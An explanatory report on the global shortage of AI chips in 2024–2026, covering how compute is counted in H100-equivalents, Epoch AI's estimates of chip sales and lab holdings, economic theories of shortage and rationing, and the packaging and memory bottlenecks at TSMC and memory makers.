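# Global compute scarcity in 2024 and 2025: who was short of AI chips, why demand outran supply, and what it means for AI progress

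## What AI compute is and when it counts as scarce

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialized chips housed by the thousand in data centers, and many users rent them by the hour. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies, cloud providers, universities and governments reported that they could not get enough compute, even though the world's stock of AI chips was multiplying every year. Their problems were not all the same. A cloud company might have the money for chips but no delivery date, a startup might find the rent too high, and a university department might never have had the budget.

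### Accelerators and the unit for counting them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. Training or running a language model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. An accelerator performs thousands of them at once, which makes it far faster at this work than an ordinary processor. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a series called Trainium.

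Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second, but the figure means little without the number format. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public datasets on the inputs to AI. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Since chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them is not very informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

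H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

The unit is based on chips' on-paper specifications and leaves out memory and networking. When a chip writes an answer, it has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each new token (a piece of text, roughly a short word), and its arithmetic circuits often sit idle while the data arrives. Memory bandwidth limits how fast that data can move. Large models also run across many chips, so the links between chips matter too. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that such limits can make a chip much slower than its advertised speed.

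The omission matters. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to the measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e totals are still the best common yardstick for how much hardware exists, but they are a poorer guide to how many users it can serve. They also include chips that have reached a customer but are not yet running.

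### What the chips are for

Training creates a model by running many chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's numbers until it predicts its data well. Inference is running the finished model for users. Experiment compute is used for research runs that test ideas, usually before a developer commits to a final training run. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general models, use one limited fleet of chips for all three, so chips that are serving users are unavailable for experiments.

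Final training runs get most of the publicity but use only a modest share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. For this reason, Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Corporation's center on AI and security, prefers to contrast research compute with serving compute. In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, he cited reports that put the research share at about 60 percent.

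Heim also explained why the compute needed to serve a model can grow abruptly. If ten times as many people each use the model ten times as heavily, the developer needs close to a hundred times the compute. Inference also peaks while users are awake, whereas training runs around the clock. A lab with a suddenly popular product may have to move chips from research to serving users.

### From wafer to rented hour

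A company such as Nvidia spends a year or longer on an accelerator's layout, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, then sends the files to a chip factory, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimeters across. It needs lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

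SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. TSMC joins the processor and memory on one base in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI lists processor dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging as the critical inputs to a frontier chip.

Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that what people call a Hopper GPU has 35,000 parts and weighs 70 pounds (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). The servers go into a data center, which has to supply cooling and roughly twice the electricity the chips alone would draw.

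The owner of the chips may be a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). It may also be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. Rents are quoted per GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Even the most prominent labs rent most of their hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use.

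Output along this chain grows only as fast as its slowest step, so adding capacity elsewhere does not help until that bottleneck is relieved. The bottleneck can move, for example from packaging to memory or electricity. Even finished chips cannot be used without a building that has the power to run them.

### Shortage, high price, unequal access

Economists distinguish scarcity, the permanent condition of wants exceeding means, from a shortage, which is narrower and usually temporary, as Economic Futures' *Scarcity vs Shortages* explains. In a shortage, buyers willing to pay the going price cannot get the quantity they want. Macmillan's *Why Does the Market Price Rise* gives the example of natural gas priced at $2.75 a unit in a market that would balance at $3. Buyers want 11.5 trillion units and sellers offer 9.1 trillion, so the shortage is 2.4 trillion units.

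A hypothetical example shows how a shortage differs from other conditions that people call scarcity. A cloud company has 100 chips to rent, and a frontier lab, a startup and a university want them.

| Condition | Rent per chip-hour | Lab | Startup | University | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | $2 | wants 90, gets 75 | wants 40, gets 20 | wants 20, gets 5 | orders for 50 chips |
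| High price that clears the market | $4 | wants 75, gets 75 | wants 20, gets 20 | wants 5, gets 5 | nothing |
| Unequal access | $2 | wants 60, gets 60 | wants 25, gets 25 | can use 20, can pay for 5 | 10 idle chips |

The university ends up with five chips every time, and a survey that asked only how many chips it had would find no difference.

In the shortage, all the buyers have the money, but the seller has to turn some of them away. Either a higher rent or 50 more chips would end the queue. At $4 there is no queue, though the startup may well complain of a shortage because it remembers paying $2. A larger supply of chips would help it, as would a way to do its work with fewer, but a legal cap at $2 would only bring the queue back. Under unequal access, compute is on sale, but some groups cannot afford it or are legally barred from buying it. Here ten chips stand idle while the university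 has work for them, so building another ten would not help. A research grant would, as would public compute, which governments pay for and allocate to researchers or firms. If the obstacle were an export ban, a grant would not help either.

People have long confused high prices with shortages. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked in what sense the United States could be short of engineers. *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes Alchian and Arrow on the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, when households that could no longer afford servants at the new wage said none were available.

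It would be a mistake, though, to treat every rising price as a sign that the market clears. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, showed that a shortage can persist while the price climbs. In his model the price rises in proportion to the shortage, and demand keeps growing in the meantime. For a single market the result is simple. Let *e* be the number of chips by which demand grows each month at an unchanged price, *m* the number of chips by which a one-dollar rise narrows the gap between demand and supply, and *k* the monthly price rise for each missing chip. Then:

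- the shortage settles at *e* ÷ (*m* × *k*);
- the price ends up rising by *e* ÷ *m* each month.

With *e* = 10, *m* = 20 and *k* = one cent, the market stays 50 chips short and the rent rises by 50 cents a month for as long as demand keeps growing. If sellers react twice as fast, the shortage halves but the rent rises at the same rate. It is therefore impossible to tell from price data alone whether a shortage exists. In Arrow's account, the direct sign of a shortage is unfilled orders.

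Whether a high price is a good way to share out a scarce thing is a separate matter, and Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), gave it a precise form. He took as ideal the allocation that people would choose if all had the same income. Equal rations miss this ideal because needs differ, and a market price misses it because incomes differ. The advantage of the price system is

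δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]

where V[ε] is the variance of needs, V[λ] the variance in how much an extra dollar matters to each buyer, p the market-clearing price and B the strength with which demand responds to price. Prices do better when needs vary widely and incomes do not, rations when incomes are far apart and needs alike. In the invented shortage, equal rations of 33 chips would leave the university with 13 that it cannot use and the lab 57 short.

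Both variances are huge for compute, so the formula gives no quick answer. It also assumes supply is fixed, but high chip prices help pay for new factories. And it applies to goods whose fair distribution a society values for its own sake, which is easier to argue for compute used in scientific research than for compute used in most commercial AI.

### Why sellers ration

Many sellers in this market have preferred to ration compute by queue, quota, contract or managerial decision rather than charge more. "We allocate fairly," Huang told analysts in February 2024. Robison explains that customers who suspected favoritism might order more than they needed or turn to Nvidia's rival AMD. Padded orders would also make a shortage look worse than it is, so order books should be treated with caution as evidence. Fortune (2024) reported that by September customers saw each chip they received as a gain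 for themselves and a loss for their competitors, and that Huang was trying to divide the supply without damaging relationships. A company that expects to sell to the same few large customers for years has reason to forgo some revenue now.

Long contracts work in the same direction. An unused GPU-hour can't be sold later, and the owner has to pay for the chip regardless, so it can make sense to give a discount to a customer who commits to renting it. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, noted that industries with expensive equipment and output that can't be stored often ration through contracts that fix each customer's place in line. He found that such contracts can achieve most of the efficiency gains of a spot market, where the price moves with supply and demand. However, they make the going price hard to determine. Private long-term deals dominate the compute market,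 so changes in spot rents seldom affect existing contract prices, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, a Taiwanese account of reporting by The Information. Favored customers may also pay less for the same hardware. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relays an analyst report that SpaceX had charged small renters more than bulk clients such as Anthropic. So one buyer can face a shortage while another, with an older contract, has all the chips it wants.

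Subscriptions lead AI providers to ration compute among individual users. A flat monthly fee suits most internet services, Heim pointed out, because a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one. With AI, ten times the use costs roughly ten times as much, so at $20 a month the heaviest users can use more compute than their fee covers. The provider can raise the fee, cap usage or quietly move people to a smaller model. Heim expected companies to ration by price eventually, but in spring 2026 he judged that they would rather impose limits, so that everybody still got some access. Customers who pay by the token already pay more when they use more.

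### From the H100 rush to December 2026

Sales of AI computing power surged in 2023 as buyers rushed to get H100s. In early 2024 Nvidia was openly allocating its limited supply among customers, and that November Huang still expected demand to exceed supply for several more quarters, according to Fortune (2024). Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, was delayed, and in February 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted him on "anxious and impatient" customers. At the end of 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production. Rents climbed for most of the following year, subscribers ran into usage limits in the spring of 2026, and in June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that token demand was apparently growing much faster than supply. Shortages first showed signs of easing in the fall. New US restrictions threatened Asian data centers' business with Chinese customers, and the data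 centers began offering spare capacity to American buyers as rents slipped, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and within days its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some startups were quietly trying to rent out unneeded servers. Rental indices nevertheless stayed fairly stable, according to a TechCrunch report summarized in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, which may point more to a poor distribution of chips than to an excess of them. However, those indices draw mostly on neoclouds, while hyperscalers account for most of the demand.

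## Chip-sales estimates: how much compute exists, who holds it and how fast demand grew

Chipmakers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so figures for the world's compute are estimates based on revenue, prices and electricity use. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on the chips sold, the companies that own them and the labs that use them. These data measure supply fairly well but shortage only indirectly, because they count delivered chips and not unfilled orders.

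### From revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, and it reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives told investors. It divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate the number of chips sold, then converts that number into H100 equivalents (H100e).

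Nvidia's revenue from Blackwell chips was $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each chip sold for $33,000 to $42,000. At about $37,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 300,000 chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 750,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). About two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, which would put about 200,000 of the chips in that year, close to the 201,000 in Epoch AI's table for the end of 2024.

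Price is probably the weakest part of these estimates. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of the revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which suggests nearly $30,000 each. Part of the gap may come from rounding, from revenue for complete servers, or from revenue for a cheaper chip that Epoch AI doesn't list separately.

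The model's total is about 0.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e) lower than Huang's figures imply. It estimates 2.54 million Blackwell shipments, while he put them at 3 million. Its estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers is higher than his, which partly offsets the difference.

Other makers disclose less. For Google's TPUs, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. It estimates how much of that revenue comes from Google and divides by a price built up from component costs plus Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for the company's main 2024 chip range from 200,000 to 450,000 units.

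Chip estimates can be far off, as one for Amazon shows. You et al. estimated that two large data centers held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, guessed that this was about half of the total, and so put the total at 2 to 3 million by the end of 2025. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Some of the difference could be chips that Amazon had received but not yet installed. If all of it was error, the midpoint of the estimate was too high by about 0.7 million H100e, a lot for Amazon but less than 4 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges typically run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

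### The stock and what each year added

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, but fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if chips go into service a quarter after their sale, and 12 million if they take two quarters. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. The full delay after a sale may be longer, because Nvidia may record the sale when the chips reach a server assembler, before any cloud company has them.

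A delay of three months makes such a difference because most of the stock is so new. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Working backwards from 20 million gives approximately:

| Year | Added during the year (H100e) | Total sold by year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 1.7 million |
| 2024 | 4.9 million | 6.7 million |
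| 2025 | 13.3 million | 20 million |

Two-thirds of the AI compute the industry had ever sold was therefore less than a year old. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this hardly matters because most of the compute was so new.

The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a forecasting project, offers a rough check on the total. It projects 100 million H100e worldwide for December 2027 and describes this as ten times the March 2025 level, which implies about 10 million at the earlier date. Epoch AI's figures imply close to 9 million.

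The total stock of AI compute and the amount added each year grow at different rates. In the latest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, Juniewicz and You find that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. This updates Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 3.3-fold a year, but the earlier figure measured growth in total capacity since 2022 and included the 2023 surge. After such a surge, the stock grows faster than additions for a while because it starts so small. In 2025, the stock grew 3-fold and additions grew 2.7-fold. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow toward the same rate.

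Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in additions, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Growth in computing power also depends heavily on how fast each new chip is. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled.

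### Owners and users

Ownership became more concentrated during the shortage. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, with close to 4 million of it in its own TPUs. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

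Four of the five hyperscalers rent chips out, so these shares don't show who could get compute. They also run AI labs and use chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't establish which of these uses is largest. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind has to share the rest with search, advertising and other products.

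To find out what the labs had, Epoch AI combines their disclosures with cloud bills, power figures and studies of individual data centers. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 are:

| Lab | Compute in use (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
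| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e. That would be 38 percent of the world's compute if 16 million H100e were running, and 51 percent if 12 million were. Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that the labs probably had less than half therefore depends on how quickly buyers got their chips running. It also depends on what counts as a lab's compute. Epoch AI's total for OpenAI, for instance, excludes the Microsoft servers that ran OpenAI models for Microsoft's own customers.

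### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its compute capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes the company's growth in users, revenue and compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* puts year-end capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

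How many H100e a megawatt supports depends on which chips it powers. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an A100 (the generation before Hopper) draws about 930 watts, an H100 about 1,450 and a Blackwell GB200 about 2,090. A megawatt therefore supports about 340 H100e if it powers A100s, 690 if it powers H100s and 1,210 if it powers Blackwells.

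A simplified version with rounded shares comes close to Epoch AI's results:

- End of 2023: 200 megawatts, half A100s and half H100s. 100 × 340 + 100 × 690 = 103,000 H100e.
- End of 2024: another 400 megawatts, all H100s. 103,000 + 400 × 690 = 379,000 H100e.
- End of 2025: another 1,300 megawatts, two-thirds Blackwells and one-third H100s. 379,000 + 867 × 1,210 + 433 × 690 = about 1,727,000 H100e.

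Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for rounding and delays, gives:

| End of | Disclosed power | Compute (H100e) | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 watts |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 watts |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 watts |

In two years, OpenAI's power supply grew 9.5-fold and its compute grew about 17-fold. Compute grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt, so using gigawatts to measure compute understates its growth.

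The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figures cover only computing equipment. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that they do. If they also include cooling and other building loads, the total for 2025 drops to just over 1 million H100e. At going rental rates, OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year, which is very close to the power-based estimate. The estimates for 2024 agree less closely, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power in the version that Epoch AI used for the comparison.

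The estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 rests mainly on its spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was then paying for compute at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that would cover about 209,000 H100e running continuously. The 2025 estimate starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent as large. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

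### Why demand grew faster than supply

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI wanted at least as much compute as it obtained. Production records show why chip factories could not raise output to match demand.

Training runs are part of the explanation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. Both rates are well above the recent growth in chip sales. But final training runs alone can't have kept the labs' fleets busy. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform that many in under two days at its peak 8-bit speed, and perhaps in a week or two at realistic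 speeds.

Experiments took up much more compute. OpenAI devoted half of its compute to research and training in 2025. At the year-end level, that half would be about 870,000 H100e, more than twice the company's entire fleet a year earlier. Researchers have since also started using chips to run coding agents. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of these agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay.

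Serving a user request also came to require more compute. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and every extra token requires another pass through the model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer.

Agents add to this because they work with long inputs: an agent that is fixing a program may read thousands of lines of code to write a few. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out what that costs for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on Blackwell chips. The chips have to do arithmetic and move data, and because they can do both at once, the slower task sets the pace. Suppose a rack of 72 chips serves *B* users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. In the basic version of the calculation, the batch takes

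max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds

The rack spends most of the 869 milliseconds reading the model from memory a thousand times, once for every token of the answers. Each read takes the same time for one user as for 800, so additional users add little time at first. Beyond about 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and a larger batch brings no further gain. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users.

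Epoch AI then fitted a fuller version to 111 real test runs and applied it to the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. Together, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to inputs of 8,000 tokens. With inputs 16 times as long, at 128,000 tokens, they could generate only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many.

Falling costs also encouraged more use. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Total compute is the number of tokens multiplied by the compute per token, so if the compute per token falls to a fifth and people respond by using ten times as many tokens, total compute doubles. Cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile, and some customers spend the savings on a larger model. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from falling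 costs, because token counts don't separate their effect from that of new users and better models.

The number of tokens processed rose quickly. Trade reports put traffic on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, at 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. OpenAI stated on March 31, 2026 that the API was processing more than 15 billion. Traffic therefore grew about 2.5-fold in about six months, or more than sixfold at an annual rate, excluding ChatGPT. By May 2026 Google claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or 72 billion a minute. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or around 300 billion a minute.

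Epoch AI notes that both Google's token count and the estimate for all providers had been growing by around 10 times a year. It estimates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grew by 3.4 times a year. These rates are not strictly comparable. Token counts usually combine input and output, although output takes far more memory traffic, and a token in a search summary probably comes from a much smaller model than one in an agent's code. If small models produced most of the new tokens, demand for compute grew by less than 10 times a year. Longer inputs for agents would have made it grow faster.

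OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt of compute each year. The Decoder quotes Friar as firmly believing that more compute would have brought faster growth. The steady ratio is consistent with that, but a company that orders compute to match its expected sales would show the same ratio.

### Was there enough compute in other hands?

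If the five best-equipped labs used less than half of the world's compute, perhaps compute was plentiful and the labs that complained of a shortage just didn't hold it.

The token estimates lend this some support. Blackwell chips made up only about 40 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI finds that they could have served all the tokens that providers were processing in spring 2026, even with a trillion-parameter model, if inputs were short or medium in length. However, the calculation assumes that every Blackwell chip was used for inference, and labs needed many of them for research. Epoch AI also estimates that demand at current prices could be anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper end assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as some do at Apple. The chips can generate 500 million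 tokens a second with the longest inputs, which may well be too few to meet such demand.

A more basic objection is that compute outside the five labs wasn't necessarily spare. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, open models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics as likely users, but doesn't attempt a full breakdown. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. The recommendation systems choose what people see on Instagram and help sell ads, so Meta would have given up revenue by renting those chips to OpenAI. No figures show how many chips were idle worldwide.

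Some companies did rent out their compute once the offer was high enough. In 2026 SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the rent would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, nearly three times what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was paying in 2024. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

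Compute was scarce even though a well-funded lab could get it from other holders, because the lab had to outbid someone who already had a use for it or wait for new chips. OpenAI had about 6 percent of all the compute sold by the end of 2024 and nearly 9 percent a year later, and it took about a tenth of what chipmakers added in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4 times a year, against 3 times for OpenAI. We can only forecast how long the two labs can keep outgrowing the world's supply.

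## Production and construction records: what held supply back

Chipmakers ran short of packaging in 2023, and by 2026 memory and the most advanced wafers were short as well. Some cloud companies had chips but no powered buildings to put them in. The evidence comes mainly from earnings calls and trade analysts. Executives tend to give growth rates or call capacity "tight" without saying how much they can produce, so figures for monthly capacity are nearly always analysts' estimates.

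### CoWoS packaging

In July 2023 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company could make enough AI processors but could not package them fast enough (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). Nearly every designer of accelerators relied on TSMC's CoWoS packaging process.

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how TSMC packages processors and memory together. TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, which will become the interposer, the base through which processor and memory communicate. The interposer has no transistors. TSMC etches narrow holes into the wafer, fills them with copper to carry power and signals up and down, and lays several layers of wiring on top. Machines then place tested processors and memory stacks on the wafer, an oven melts the solder that joins them, and resin fills the gaps. TSMC turns the wafer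 over and grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimeter, until the copper shows on the back. It then cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server.

Outside packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor could do similar work, but they had to buy the interposers from a chip factory. They also had little reason to hurry. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, explains that their margins were thin and that a mistake on an AI package can ruin four processor chips and eight memory stacks, compared with one chip on an ordinary package.

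Shilov also relays a September 2023 interview in which TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs. Liu called the shortage temporary and expected new capacity to relieve it in a year and a half, or by early 2025. TSMC expanded quickly, but the expected date of relief kept moving back. In October 2024 the company announced that CoWoS capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and that demand would still exceed supply, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). Longport's *TSMC Conference Call* reports that during 2024 Wei expected tight supply through 2025 and some relief in 2026. In July 2026 he told investors that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

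Equipment was one constraint on supply. TrendForce's *CoWoS Capacity Shortage Challenges AI Chip Demand, while Taiwanese Manufacturers Expand* (2024) reports that J.P. Morgan traced the shortage mainly to interposers, because making their copper-filled holes requires high-precision machines with long delivery times. TSMC could at first rush-order machines to fill an existing plant, but a new plant takes much longer. In July 2023 it announced one costing about $2.9 billion and scheduled production for mid-2027.

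Analysts expect TSMC to expand its monthly CoWoS packaging capacity greatly, but their estimates differ a good deal. TSMC was aiming for 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC struggles to meet demand for CoWoS packaging*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives an estimate of 106,000 for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027, while World Journal's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝* puts 2026 capacity at 140,000. A brokerage forecast in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* is only 180,000 for the end of 2027 and 220,000 a year later.

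### Why twice the wafers did not mean twice the chips

A simple calculation gives a ceiling on the number of accelerators that TSMC can package:

accelerators a month = wafers a month × packages per wafer

Packages per wafer depend on package size. For rectangles of area *S* on a round wafer of diameter *d* (here 300 millimeters), engineers use the approximation

packages per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)

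The first term divides the wafer's area by the package's area, and the second subtracts the pieces lost along the curved edge.

Chip designers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one step, 858 square millimeters according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. If a large GPU die fills one reticle and a memory stack fills an eighth of one, an H100 package would need 1.75 reticles for its one GPU die and room for six stacks. A Blackwell package would need 3 for its two dies and eight stacks. Real packages are somewhat larger because the parts need gaps between them.

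| | H100-sized | Blackwell-sized |
|---|---|---|
| Package area | 1,500 mm² | 2,570 mm² |
| Packages per wafer | 30 | 14 |
| Ceiling at 40,000 wafers a month | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| Compute per wafer (H100e) | 30 | 35 |

A customer that moves from H100s to Blackwells therefore needs about twice as many packaging wafers to get the same number of chips. Each Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast, so the compute per wafer rises by only a sixth, or by a third if a better layout fits 16 packages on the wafer. With either layout, doubling the wafers would give 2.3 to 2.7 times as much compute, which is close to the 2.7-fold growth in sales that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia's customers didn't all switch at once and other companies' chips went through the same lines. Still, it suggests the growth came mostly from additional packaging wafers.

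Actual output falls well below the ceiling. TSMC loses some packages to defects, and Nvidia was using only 40 to 50 percent of CoWoS capacity in early 2024. Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips.

Chip packages are still getting larger. The research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship worldwide in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them, and puts demand for CoWoS at 2.165 million wafers, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. That comes to about ten accelerators per wafer, or slightly more excluding the wafers that carry server processors. For 2028, TSMC plans a package of 14 reticles, which would cover more than a sixth of a wafer. Rectangular panels waste less space than round wafers, and TSMC plans to start mass production on them around the end of 2028.

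### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of up to 12 chips of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and stacks of 16 are planned for the next generation. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM, which competes for production capacity with everything else they sell. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of standard DRAM, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, which summarizes work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The ratio could approach four with the next generation. At the current ratio, a company making 100 units of standard DRAM that moved a fifth of its wafers to HBM would make 80 units of standard DRAM and fewer than 7 of HBM.

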